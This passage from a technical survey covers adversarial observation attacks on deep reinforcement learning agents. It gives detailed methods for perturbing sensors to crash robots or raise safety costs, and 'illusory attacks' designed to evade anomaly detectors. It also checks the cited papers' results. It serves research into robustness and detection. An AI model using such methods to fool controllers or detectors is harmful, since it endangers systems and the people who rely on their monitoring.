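An attacker who wants to avoid detection may perturb only a few observations. In Lin and colleagues' formulation, the attacker chooses both the perturbations δₜ and the switches bₜ, where bₜ is 1 if the attacker perturbs the observation at step t and 0 otherwise. The attacker minimises the victim's return subject to Σ bₜ ≤ Γ, with Γ much smaller than the episode length. There are too many possible schedules to search, and each attack changes the observations that follow.

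They therefore use a rule of thumb, the strategically timed attack. The attacker measures how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s).

For a DQN, a softmax first converts the Q-values into probabilities. The attacker strikes whenever c(s) reaches a threshold β, so a higher threshold means fewer strikes. At each strike, the attacker uses the Carlini–Wagner method to search for a perturbation that makes the agent take its least preferred action.

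In tests on DQN and A3C agents playing five Atari games (Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Chopper Command), with pixel changes below 0.007, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the reward on average as much as attacking all of them. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in most of the games, but not in Pong.

The result shows that most perturbations in a continuous attack are unnecessary. It is less clear how much the timing rule contributes, because the experiment didn't test attacks at a randomly chosen quarter of the steps. If a few mistakes are enough to ruin a game, random timing might also do well.

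The rule can miss the best plan for the same reason as a greedy attack. In the car example, c is only 0.28 at the start, because the three Q-values are close together. Suppose in C a right action is worth 10 and a wrong one 0, so that c is almost 1 there. With β = 0.5, the attacker would wait for a state like C, but the car never goes there on its own, so the car would finish with the full 11. With β = 0.25, the attacker would attack at the start but make the car brake instead of steering it towards C.

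For a DQN, the rule also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward in the car example were a tenth as large, c at the start would fall from 0.28 to 0.03, although the decision would be the same. The attacker therefore has to set β, or the temperature of the softmax, separately for each game.

### Are high-variance frames always better targets?

Xiao and colleagues, who built masks from the frames with the highest Q-value variance, state a corollary that is false in general, even for an attacker who strikes only once. According to the corollary, if the variance at time step A is at least as high as at time step B, changing the observation at A leaves a return no higher than changing it at B.

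Their proof assumes that the frame with the higher variance also has the wider range of Q-values. With more than two actions, this does not follow. Compare two frames with four actions each:

| Frame | Q-values | Variance | Loss from worst action | Loss from second-best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 33.3 | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 12, 6, 6, 0 | 24.0 | 12 | 6 |

Frame X has the higher variance, but frame Y is the better target whether the attacker can force the worst action or can only push the agent to its second choice.

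Discounting causes another difficulty when the high-variance frame comes later. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 12 that occurs 19 steps after a possible loss of 10 is worth only 9.9 when discounted to the earlier frame. The proof handles this case by requiring the frames to be close together or the later loss to be large enough, but the corollary omits this condition. The objection doesn't apply if the attacker's goal is to reduce the undiscounted score, as in most experiments.

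The claim is much sounder with two actions and no discounting, because the variance is then half the square of the gap between the Q-values, so a higher variance always means that switching the action reduces the return more. But the attack must first switch the action, and a wider gap is harder to close. In a linear network, a perturbation of a given size can shift the gap by at most a fixed amount, so one that is large enough to switch the action in an unimportant frame may be too small in an important one.

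Variance is least reliable when the attack will continue. Suppose all three of the car's first actions gave a reward of 1. The Q-values would all be 11, so their variance would be zero, and a single attack at the start would not lower the return. Yet an attacker who can attack again in C could make the car drift and cut its return from 11 to 1. Judged by the ordinary Q-values, the start would seem not worth attacking, even though any damaging attack has to begin there.

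The TORCS experiment compared ways of building a mask rather than times to attack, so it does not settle whether variance is a good guide to timing. A direct test would use the same attack the same number of times in high-variance, low-variance and randomly chosen frames. Variance may well prove a useful but fallible guide in such a test.

### Choosing which readings to change

An attacker can also choose which parts of an observation to alter. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a four-wheeled robot that has to avoid hazards. When the perturbation was spread evenly over its sensors, the robot made small detours but still reached its goal. It ran into hazards and failed when the same budget was concentrated on the readings from in front of it.

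Their attack, STAR, trains a network to produce a mask M(s) that marks each sensor reading as critical (1) or not (0). This is different from a universal mask, since it sets the size of each change and depends on the state. The perturbation is

η = ε [βM(s) + (1 − β)(1 − M(s))] sign(∇J),

where β here is a weight between 0 and 1. The direction of each change comes from an ordinary sign gradient, as in FGSM. The mask network learns by reinforcement learning, with the victim's return over attacked episodes as the quantity to minimise. Additional entropy terms favour decisive choices by both the attacker and the attacked victim. STAR therefore plans ahead in deciding how much to change each reading, but not in deciding which way to push it.

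The attacks targeted PPO policies for two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal. The table gives the average reward per step over 20 episodes. The strongest competing attack was DI²-FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM that randomly transforms the input before computing gradients.

| Robot and budget | No attack | FGSM | DI²-FGSM, 20 steps | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliengo, ε = 0.025 | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.674 | 0.622 |
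| ANYmal, ε = 0.1 | 1.141 | 0.947 | 0.782 | 0.714 |

STAR cut Aliengo's reward by 33.9%, compared with 28.4% for DI²-FGSM. On ANYmal, the reductions were 37.4% and 31.5%. The paper's figures of 45.4% and 38.2% are wrong because they are relative to Aliengo's normal reward, not ANYmal's. ANYmal's falls rose from 0.025% of control steps to 0.746%, or from about one every 40 seconds to one every 1.3 seconds. STAR's advantage over DI²-FGSM is fairly clear on ANYmal, at about four standard errors if the episodes are independent, and less clear on Aliengo, at about two.

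STAR mainly changed the readings for the robots' body orientation and front legs, in a pattern that repeated over time, possibly in step with the gait. So although it selects which sensor readings to change, not when to change them, it may also have learned something about timing.

The reason for STAR's advantage is uncertain. Sign-gradient attacks normally limit the change to each reading separately, so changing one sensor less does not allow a larger change to another. By its formula, STAR never changes any reading by the full ε. Its advantage may instead come from limiting changes that alter the victim's actions without lowering the victim's long-term return. None of the competing attacks learned from the victim's return, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of selecting readings from the benefit of planning ahead.

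The theory does not explain the gain either. Zhang, Duan and colleagues derive a necessary and a sufficient condition for a successful attack, both based on a quantity δ that adds up the changes in the victim's action probabilities. Because probabilities sum to 1, the increases and decreases cancel, and δ is zero for every attack. The necessary condition therefore always holds. At any state the attacked victim can reach, the sufficient condition holds only if the attack leaves the action probabilities unchanged.

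## How do attackers learn or predict where a perturbation will lead?

When the victim observes camera images or robot sensor readings, an attacker can't solve the adversary's Bellman equation exactly but can approximate the solution. The attacker can use reinforcement learning to train an adversary that lowers the victim's return, or build a model that predicts what the environment will do next and search it for perturbations that lead to bad outcomes for the victim.

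### Practising on the victim

The attacker faces its own Markov decision process, so an ordinary learning algorithm can train it on runs of the victim. This is difficult because each of the attacker's actions is a whole observation, so the attacker must choose as many numbers as the victim has inputs.

Russo and Proutiere trained their attacker with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm whose policy outputs one continuous action instead of a probability for each possible action. The attacker needs only the true states and the victim's rewards. A fixed last layer multiplies each perturbation x by min(1, ε/‖x‖), which keeps its l2 norm within the budget ε. Russo and Proutiere trained each attack at ε = 0.05 and tested other budgets by changing ε in the last layer, without retraining.

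One of Russo and Proutiere's tasks was MountainCar, in which an underpowered car loses a point per step until it gets up a hill, for at most 200 steps. The DQN victim averaged −103.4 without an attack, −134.6 under a gradient attack and −163.2 under the learned attack. An attacker who also knew the victim's policy reached −173.6 by replacing part of its random exploration noise with the gradient that makes the victim's least likely action more likely. They did this only at random steps, because an attacker who always explored along the gradient would tend to settle on a per-state attack.

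The attacks did less damage to victims with continuous actions. The gradient attack had little effect on them at the budgets tested, and the drop in reward from the learned attack at ε = 0.07 was less than half as large in a continuous version of MountainCar as in the discrete one. An attack trained on one victim worked about as well on others trained for the same task, which matters for an attacker who can't train on the real target.

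The Pong attack used a hand-designed filter to avoid the huge action space. The filter located the ball and the two paddles, which gave four coordinates, and the attacker could shift one coordinate by one pixel per step. With so few choices, a DQN could serve as the attacker. After about 500 episodes of training, the victim's score had fallen from the maximum to nearly the minimum. The change to the image corresponded to ε = 0.013, altered only the newest frame and used whole grey levels, so it would survive storage in 8 bits. But the method requires someone to know which few objects matter, which is easy in Pong and much harder in a street scene.

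*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* applies the same idea to walking robots with a more widely used algorithm, PPO. At each step, the attacker's network takes the true state s and outputs a perturbation Δ. The attacker clips s + Δ to within ε of s in every sensor value, passes the result to the victim, and records s, Δ, the negative of the victim's reward and the next state. PPO then updates the attacker's network from batches of these records. The attack, which later papers call SA-RL, doesn't require the victim's gradients.

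A small grid world in the same paper shows that the weakness can lie in the policy itself rather than in a neural network's errors. The agent had an exact table of values and an optimal policy, and the attacker could only misreport the agent's position as a neighbouring square. The trained attacker still repeatedly steered it into a trap.

### Splitting the attack in two

SA-RL has to learn by trial and error both what the victim should do wrong and which false observation will make it do so. An attacker with the victim's weights can compute the false observation instead. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces PA-AD, an attack that separates the two tasks. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, decides how the victim's behaviour should change. An "actor", which does no learning, then uses gradients to find a perturbation that produces that change.

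When the victim is deterministic and has a fixed list of actions, the director chooses one of them. The actor then runs a targeted attack, searching within the budget for the observation that raises that action's score furthest above the others. In the earlier example of the car that can track, brake or drift, the director would try all three and find that drifting leads to the lowest return if the attack continues. The actor would then look for an observation that makes the car drift.

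This shrinks the search because the false observation affects the environment only through the victim's action. Two perturbations that make a memoryless victim brake have the same consequences, so the attacker doesn't need to learn about them separately. For a stack of four Atari frames, SA-RL chooses 28,224 numbers at each step, while the director chooses among at most 18 actions.

In principle, it also does not weaken the attack. The best possible attack makes a deterministic victim take a particular action in each state. The director can specify that action, and a perfect actor will find a perturbation that causes it, because at least one exists. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director therefore yields an optimal attack.

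When a victim draws its actions at random, the attacker can change the probabilities by different amounts. The director outputs a direction d, a list of numbers, one per action, that sum to zero, and the actor pushes the probabilities along d as far as the budget allows. Suppose a victim chooses "up" with probability 0.7 in some state, and permitted perturbations can move this anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9. If the policy in all other states stays fixed, the victim's value either rises or falls steadily as this probability increases, so the attacker only needs to consider 0.4 and 0.9. The general theorem is that some optimal attack always pushes as far as it can in its chosen direction, so the director only has to find the direction.

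The guarantee depends on the actor solving its problem exactly, which it doesn't in practice. For random victims, Sun and colleagues replaced the strict requirement to follow d with a compromise,

maximise ‖π(·|s̃) − π(·|s)‖ + λ cos(π(·|s̃) − π(·|s), d),

where s̃ is the false observation and cos measures how closely the actual change lines up with d. The result hardly depended on the weight λ. Against ordinary Atari agents the actor took a single FGSM step. If that step fails to produce the named action, the director can learn to ask for something else, but the combined attack may no longer be the best possible. For continuous actions, the director names a target action, such as a set of joint torques, and the actor brings the victim's output as close to it as it can.

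### How much damage learned attackers do

Sun and colleagues tested PA-AD on the same PPO victims that earlier work used for SA-RL. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. Robust Sarsa, which trains its own critic but chooses each perturbation as if it were the last, was the strongest per-state attack on all four robots.

| Robot and budget | No attack | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
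|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ε = 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant, ε = 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The negative numbers in the table come from the learned attackers, which made HalfCheetah and Ant travel backwards, whereas Robust Sarsa brought them roughly to a standstill. Running backwards takes a coordinated series of wrong movements, and a step-by-step attack has no way to plan one.

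The comparison is not quite even, because the attacks had different numbers of attempts and more attempts help an attack look stronger. The SA-RL figures are the best of 100 to 200 attackers trained with different settings, the Robust Sarsa figures are the best of 30 critics, and the PA-AD figures are the best of 50 attackers. This can't explain PA-AD's lead over SA-RL, since PA-AD had fewer attempts, but it may explain some of SA-RL's fairly small lead over Robust Sarsa on Hopper and Walker2d.

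PA-AD's largest advantage over SA-RL was on Ant, which has 111 sensor values and only eight torques. This fits the argument about the size of the search. SA-RL won on HalfCheetah, which has 17 sensor values and six torques, so there was less to gain from a smaller search.

The difference is much larger when agents observe images. Sun and colleagues attacked DQN and A2C agents in Atari games and averaged each score over 1,000 episodes. The third column below gives the lowest score that any per-state attack achieved.

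| Game, victim and budget | No attack | Best per-state attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN, ε = 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing, DQN, ε = 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner, DQN, ε = 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest, DQN, ε = 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien, A2C, ε = 0.001 | 1,615 | 940 | 1,661 | 507 |
| Pong, A2C, ε = 0.0005 | 20 | −11 | 20 | −13 |

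SA-RL reduced the victims' rewards little more than random noise did in these games, although it trained for as many steps as PA-AD. So an attack that is optimal in theory was much weaker than FGSM, which doesn't plan. PA-AD produced the lowest average reward in all 13 combinations of game and victim that Sun and colleagues tried, though its lead on Seaquest with the DQN victim is too small to be meaningful.

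PA-AD's actor takes one FGSM step, as plain FGSM does. On Pong with the DQN victim and the same budget, plain FGSM lowered the score to −10 and PA-AD lowered it to −21. The two attacks differed in which change of action they aimed for, and this choice evidently had a large effect on the score.

All the budgets against DQN agents were below half a grey level, and the Pong budget was about a twentieth of a level, so rounding to 8 bits would erase these perturbations. The experiments are better evidence of how fragile the networks are than of what someone tampering with a camera feed could do.

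### Planning with predicted frames

Instead of practising on the victim, an attacker can predict where a perturbation will lead. Lin and colleagues' 2017 enchanting attack does this to try to bring an agent to a chosen state after H steps. The attacker needs a picture of the target state, the victim's weights and a video prediction model. This model is a network that takes recent frames and a list of actions and predicts the resulting frame. It learns from recordings of the game and needs no information about the victim.

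At each step, the attacker plans as if it controlled the agent directly. It samples 2,000 action sequences of length H, uses the model to predict where each ends, and keeps the 400 whose final frames are closest to the target in l2 distance. It then draws new sequences that resemble those 400 and repeats the process, which is called the cross-entropy method. The attacker takes only the first action of the best sequence and uses the Carlini–Wagner method to find a perturbation, with pixel changes under 0.007, that makes the victim choose that action. It then plans again from the new frame, so one failed perturbation doesn't ruin the whole plan.

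Lin and colleagues tested the attack on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games. To ensure the targets were reachable, they saved the game, played H random actions, recorded the resulting state as the target, and restored the save. When H was below 40 steps, the attack reached the target more than 70% of the time in Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Q*bert. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video model predicted poorly.

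They measured success at reaching the target, not the victim's return, and ran no per-state attack for comparison. They also didn't report how often an undisturbed agent would have come just as close, which could be fairly often over short horizons, since little on the screen changes in a few frames. Without that baseline, the 70% figure is hard to interpret. The result does show that a model of the game plus control over single actions can be enough to steer an agent over dozens of steps.

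The plan also assumes that the attacker can force any action. If the best route to the target requires an action that no permitted perturbation can trigger, the attacker will discover this only when the perturbation fails. PA-AD's director avoids this problem because it trains with the actor in place and learns which requests have no effect.

### Planning through the victim's policy

Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, put the victim's policy inside the plan. Their attacker first trains a network f to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then looks for a sequence of perturbations δ, each within the budget, that brings the predicted states ŝ as close as possible to a target the attacker has picked, such as a robot lying on the ground:

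minimise Σ d(ŝₜ, s_target), where ŝₜ₊₁ = f(ŝₜ, π(ŝₜ + δₜ)).

Here d is a distance between states. Both f and π are neural networks, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the whole sum with respect to every perturbation in the sequence and improve them together. To the extent that the model is correct, the resulting plan contains only actions that the victim would take. Weng and colleagues tested this method on simulated tasks that included balancing a pole and controlling a walker and a humanoid, and found that it degraded performance more than attacks that did not use a model.

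*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* drops the requirement for the victim's weights. The victims are controllers trained to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low, and the attacker wants to raise that cost. It doesn't know what counts as unsafe and has to infer this from 20 recordings of safe behaviour. Three networks do the work:

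- A dynamics model f, trained on the recordings, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action.
- A constraint score c gives low values to observations like those in the recordings and high values to observations that a learner visits while practising the task.
- A surrogate policy π̂ stands in for the victim. It is the same learner, which practises for reward while paying a penalty in states that c marks as suspicious.

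The attacker trains c and π̂ in alternation, for two rounds. During the attack it takes 25 sign-gradient steps, each 0.05ε long, to maximise

c(f(o, π̂(o + δ))).

The perturbation δ affects the prediction only through the surrogate's action, because the dynamics model receives the true observation o, much as the critic does in Zhang and colleagues' corrected attack.

This planner predicts only one step ahead. Any information about later steps has to come from the score, which was trained to distinguish the demonstrator's states from the learner's, not to predict future harm. A harmless but unusual state might therefore score high, and a dangerous state that neither the demonstrator nor the learner visited might get any score.

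Even so, it worked in most tests, which covered four tasks with simulated cars and drones and one driving map, each at three perturbation budgets (0.003 to 0.007 on the driving map and 0.01 to 0.20 elsewhere). In 12 of the 15 conditions, the attack raised the safety cost more than every method with the same access to the victim. In seven of those 12, it also beat per-state attacks that could read the victim's critics. In the other five, at least one attack with privileged access did as well or better, so the learned dynamics and score did not fully make up for not knowing the victim.

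Total safety cost can be a misleading measure, as the paper points out, because a car that crashes after 50 steps may accumulate a lower total than one that drives badly for 300. The experiments therefore also track violations per step and how often episodes end early.

### Pushing in time with the system

An attacker can sometimes do without a detailed model if the victim and the machine it controls form a control loop that tends to oscillate. Through resonance, small pushes in time with the oscillation build up, as they do on a playground swing.

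Suppose a controller keeps a platform at position zero. It reads the position x and velocity v and commands the acceleration −ω²x − 2ζωv, where ω sets how fast the loop oscillates and the damping ratio ζ how quickly the oscillations die out. The attacker adds an error δ of at most ε to the position reading. The platform then follows

x″ + 2ζωx′ + ω²x = −ω²δ.

If the attacker holds δ at ε, the platform settles at a distance ε from where it should be. If the attacker instead switches between +ε and −ε at each half-swing, the swings grow towards

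ε(1 + q)/(1 − q), with q = exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)),

where q is the share of each swing that remains half a cycle later. With light damping, ζ = 0.05, the limit is about 12.7ε, and no other sequence of errors within the budget can do more. The swings reach 90% of that after about seven full cycles. With ζ = 0.5 the limit is only 1.4ε.

Nothing in a per-state attack's objective favors this rhythm. At any moment, errors of +ε and −ε change the commanded acceleration by the same amount, so the maximal action difference attack scores them equally. But the error's effect on the swing depends on its sign relative to the current swing. An attacker trained on whole episodes could learn the timing, and a planner with a decent model could work it out. An attacker without such training or a model could try a few frequencies and see which one makes the machine shake.

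Limiting how fast a false reading may change does not necessarily prevent this. At 50 control steps a second, the limit that Shi and colleagues placed on ANYmal's false tilt would still let the reading swing from one extreme to the other and back every 0.8 seconds. This doesn't show how exposed a trained neural network is, since its control loop is nonlinear and may be well damped. STAR found a repeating pattern on legged robots, possibly in step with their gait, which hints at a similar effect but doesn't establish it.

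### The price of looking ahead

The attacks differ greatly in what they need before they can start. The figures for SA-RL and PA-AD on robots come from Sun and colleagues' comparison of training times.

| Attack | Victim's weights | Preparation | How far it looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russo and Proutiere, Pong | Not needed | About 500 episodes with the victim | Whole episode |
| SA-RL, robots | Not needed | 2 to 5 million steps with the victim | Whole episode |
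| PA-AD, robots | Needed | 2 to 5 million steps with the victim | Whole episode |
| Enchanting attack | Needed | Training a video model of the game | 1 to 120 steps |
| Demonstration-guided attack | Not needed | 20 recordings and 12,000 steps without the victim | One step |

SA-RL is black-box only in the sense that the attacker doesn't need the victim's weights. It still needs the victim to run for millions of steps while it reads the true state and the reward. Simulated Walker2d takes a control step every 0.008 seconds, so two million steps would last about four and a half hours on a real machine. Training 100 attackers and keeping the best, as the published results require, would take more than 18 days, with the robot falling almost continuously. In practice, the attacker needs a simulator and a copy of the victim, or at least a similar agent to practise on. Anyone testing their own agent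 has both, as well as the weights that PA-AD needs.

With planning, much of the computation happens during the attack. If the video model predicts one frame at a time, a single round of the enchanting attack at H = 40 requires predicting 80,000 frames before the agent's next move. Lin and colleagues could pause the emulator while this ran.

Planners also have to live with errors in their models, and these grow with the horizon. Suppose each prediction is off by at most e, and the environment multiplies any existing error by L at each step. After H steps the prediction can be wrong by up to

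e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹).

Over 40 steps this comes to about 10e if L = 0.9, 40e if L = 1 and 443e if L = 1.1. Young and Pugeault found that small disturbances grow in simulated walking and running, so these tasks fall under the L > 1 case. Replanning at every step helps, because the attacker never acts on the later part of an old plan. But the first action of each new plan still depends on a prediction of where the plan ends.

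A model with low prediction error can still lead to bad plans. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) demonstrates this for ordinary control. The researchers adjusted the last layer of a learned model of a pole on a cart so that it fitted held-out data about as well as before but led the planner to earn much less reward. A model can be accurate on average but wrong in the few situations that decide the outcome. This risk is particularly high for attackers because they want to drive the victim into states that it normally avoids, and recordings of normal behaviour contain little data on those states.

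Attackers trained on the real victim avoid model error, but their training can still fail. In Sun and colleagues' test on MountainCar, SA-RL reduced a DQN agent's return only to −128, even though the observation contains just two numbers. PA-AD reduced it to −199.45 in the same number of steps, close to the worst possible score of −200. Rewards in this task carry little information until the car reaches the top, so an attacker that starts from random perturbations learns slowly. PA-AD starts with perturbations that already change the victim's actions as much as possible.

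An attack's success also depends heavily on its training settings. On Walker2d, Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL and PA-AD attackers with 216 combinations of learning rates and other settings. Only one SA-RL attacker reduced the victim's return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it above 4,000, close to normal. About a fifth of the PA-AD attackers reduced it to below 2,000. Someone who trained a single SA-RL attacker on this agent would most likely have concluded that the agent was robust.

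A learned attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the damage an optimal attack could do. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the "optimal" attack did less damage than Robust Sarsa on five of the 28 agents tested, so it cannot have been optimal against those five. Four of them had trained against learned adversaries. On ordinary Hopper, the best SA-RL attacker reduced the agent's return to 636. PA-AD later reduced the same agent's return to 160 with the same budget, and neither experiment rules out an even lower return.

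## Can false observations be made to look like normal experience?

Most of the attacks described so far keep each false observation close to the true one, but few keep it consistent with the previous one. Suppose the ball in Pong has moved four pixels to the right in each of the last three frames. A false frame that shows it moving one pixel back differs from the true frame in only a few pixels, but the ball never moves that way in open play. A defender who knows the environment's dynamics can look for such steps, because attacked sequences often contain some that are very unlikely or impossible.

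### Watching the agent's actions

An attack can also be detected from the agent's actions. Tekgul and Marchal noticed that a trained agent follows one action with another about as often in each game, and that attacks disturb this pattern. Their detector, AD3 (Action Distribution Divergence Detector), checks for this change without using the images. The defender first counts how often each action follows another over 12 clean episodes, then uses another 24 to measure how far normal games stray from those proportions, in terms of KL divergence. During play, AD3 recomputes the divergence at every step and raises an alarm when it exceeds the normal range by a set margin during a window of up to 200 steps.

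At ε = 0.01, AD3 caught FGSM and four kinds of mask attack on all three Pong agents without an error. In Freeway, it was also perfect for 12 of 15 combinations of agent and attack, but it missed 20% to 50% of attacked episodes in the other three. Some attacks in Freeway changed only 20% to 30% of the agent's actions, which left much of the usual pattern in place. Breakout was difficult because an attacked game can end within 112 steps, before the counts settle. For the DQN agent in Breakout, about three alarms in ten were false under four of the attacks. Under the averaged-gradient mask, four alarms in five were false and AD3 missed four attacked episodes in five.

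These figures are probably optimistic. Tekgul and Marchal chose AD3's settings separately for each game and agent by searching for the best combination of precision and recall, which requires examples of attacked games that a defender may not have. The tests were also small. If none of ten clean episodes sets off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

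AD3 also takes time to react. In Pong it skips the first 400 steps, about 27 seconds of play, because the early counts are unstable. In one experiment the DQN agent abandoned the game when the alarm went off. It lost none of its ten games under any of the five attacks, whereas without a defence it had lost them all. However, an abandoned game doesn't count as a win, and a car on a motorway can't simply stop. Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge that an attacker can also evade AD3 by perturbing fewer steps, or by using a few perturbations to steer the agent to a chosen state.

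### Scoring the observations

Visual Foresight, an older detector that Tekgul and Marchal also tested, predicts each observation from the previous three and the agent's actions. It compares the Q-values of the predicted and received observations, and treats a large difference as a sign of attack. The agent then acts on the prediction. This restored the DQN agent's full score of 21 in Pong under FGSM at ε = 0.01. Under UAP-S it restored the score only to 0.7, and under the averaged-gradient mask the agent still scored −21. It may do worse against these two attacks because the earlier frames also carry a mask, so a prediction from them may be wrong in the same way as the observation.

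Franzmeyer and colleagues used a detector that Haider and colleagues had published in 2023. It learns from unattacked trajectories and gives every step of a new one an anomaly score aₜ. A single odd step may be chance, so the victim accumulates the evidence with a rule called CUSUM:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + aₜ − m),

where m is a reference level based on the scores of normal episodes. The total stays near zero as long as the scores are ordinary and climbs when they remain high. An alarm sounds once it passes a threshold, which the researchers set so that 3% of normal episodes would trigger one. With a large perturbation budget, this combination detected the learned attack SA-RL in 100% of episodes on three simulated tasks and in 95.6% on a fourth.

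### Limiting how much an attack shows

Franzmeyer and colleagues responded by making detectability part of the attacker's problem. An illusory attack ν minimises the victim's expected return subject to

KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ κ,

where ρ is the distribution of the observations and actions in a normal episode, and ρ_ν is the distribution of what the victim observes and does under attack. The true states don't appear in either, because the victim never sees them. The attacker chooses each false observation from the true state and everything the victim has observed and done so far, so unlike the SA-MDP attacker it has a memory.

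The KL divergence is a natural measure here because it limits every possible detector. If a detector has false-alarm rate α and misses a share β of attacked episodes, then

α ln(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/β) ≤ κ.

With α = 3% and κ = 0.1, no detector can catch more than about 17% of attacked episodes. With κ = 0, any detector raises the alarm exactly as often under attack as in normal operation. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack.

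The guarantee covers one episode. Over ten independent episodes, the divergence is ten times as large, and the same inequality allows a detection rate of up to 69%. A small κ also doesn't mean that every episode looks normal. An attacker who fills one episode in ten with absurd images and leaves the rest alone produces a divergence of only −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105.

A one-step example from the paper shows how an attack can do damage with no divergence. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. The victim observes the state and picks one of two actions, and the episode ends. Each state has a different correct action. An attacker who always shows the wrong state makes the victim choose wrongly every time. But the victim then observes A in two thirds of episodes instead of one third, so it could notice the attack over many episodes.

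The perfect attacker always shows B when the state is A, and shows A half the time when the state is B. The victim then observes

- A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3,
- B with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3,

exactly as it would without an attack. It acts correctly only when the state is B and the attacker tells the truth, which happens in a third of episodes.

If each correct action earns 1, the expected return under the perfect attack is 1/3. Franzmeyer and colleagues give 1/6, which would follow if the correct action earned 2 in state A and 1/2 in state B. With those rewards, the normal return is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1, as in the paper, and the return under the perfect attack is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

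An attacker who accepts some risk of detection can do more. The table assumes a reward of 1 for each correct action.

| Share of B episodes in which the attacker shows A | Victim observes A | Divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Four fifths | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| All | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0 |

Franzmeyer and colleagues report a divergence of about 0.11 for the unrestricted attack, roughly half the 0.23 calculated here. They may have averaged over the two observations, whereas the definition sums over them.

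The example also shows that illusory attacks depend on randomness in the environment. To keep the frequencies the same, the attacker has to show A in place of B as often as B in place of A, so the probability of the rarer state limits how often it can deceive the victim. If both states were equally likely, the attacker could deceive the victim every time without risking detection. If the environment always started in A, the attacker could show only A without risking detection.

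### Simulating a false world

Longer episodes allow a more thorough deception. The attacker first replaces the episode's true starting state with a false one. From then on, it ignores what really happens and uses its own copy of the environment to compute each new false observation from the previous one and the victim's action.

The episode looks normal to the victim because the environment's dynamics generate the false observations, so its actions appear to have their usual effects. The false starting states must also occur with their usual frequencies, and Franzmeyer and colleagues ensure this by mirroring the true starting state. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a pole that starts out leaning slightly left appears to lean slightly right. Since both directions are equally likely, the mirrored starts have the same distribution as the real ones. The victim pushes right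 to catch the pole it sees, which makes the real pole fall faster, and it keeps balancing the false pole as the real one falls.

The attack requires no training, but it needs an accurate simulator and almost complete control of what the victim observes. It also assumes that the victim can't see its true reward during the episode. If the episode ended while the pole still appeared upright, that would reveal the attack, but only after the real pole had fallen.

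False observations can be harder to pass off as normal when the attacker can't alter every sensor. In further CartPole experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues protected either the cart readings or the pole readings from the attacker and trained the victim to use the protected readings. Both made the victim more robust, and protecting the pole readings helped more.

### Training an illusory attacker

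Mirroring the start does nothing to seek out damage. To find a more harmful attack within a given κ, Franzmeyer and colleagues use dual ascent, which puts a price λ on detectability and alternates between two updates:

1. Find the attack that minimises E[return] + λ(KL − κ).
2. Replace λ with max(λ + c(KL − κ), 0), where c is a step size.

If the attack is too detectable, the price rises and the next attack is more cautious. If it is well within the limit, the price falls. (The published formula has a minus sign before λ, which would reward the attacker for being conspicuous. The description of the method implies a plus.)

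The divergence itself is hard to compute, because each false observation can depend on the entire history. Jain (2024), in *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a master's thesis, extended the exact calculation from one time step to two in a small custom environment, and the resulting attack still lowered the return significantly while being difficult to detect. For full episodes, Franzmeyer and colleagues substitute a much simpler penalty,

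‖oₜ − p(oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)‖²,

the squared distance between the false observation and the one that the dynamics would produce from the previous false observation and the victim's action. The attacker they actually trained therefore tries to make each step follow from the last. It has no separate incentive to keep the starting states, or whole episodes, at their normal frequencies.

### Detection and damage in four tasks

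The experiments covered four simulated tasks, which were balancing a pendulum, CartPole, and controlling the robots HalfCheetah and Hopper. Each entry in the table shows the victim's average return and, in brackets, the detection rate over 1,000 episodes. SA-RL and the trained illusory attack had a budget of 0.2, while the perfect attack was effectively unrestricted.

| Task | No attack | SA-RL | Trained illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
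|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
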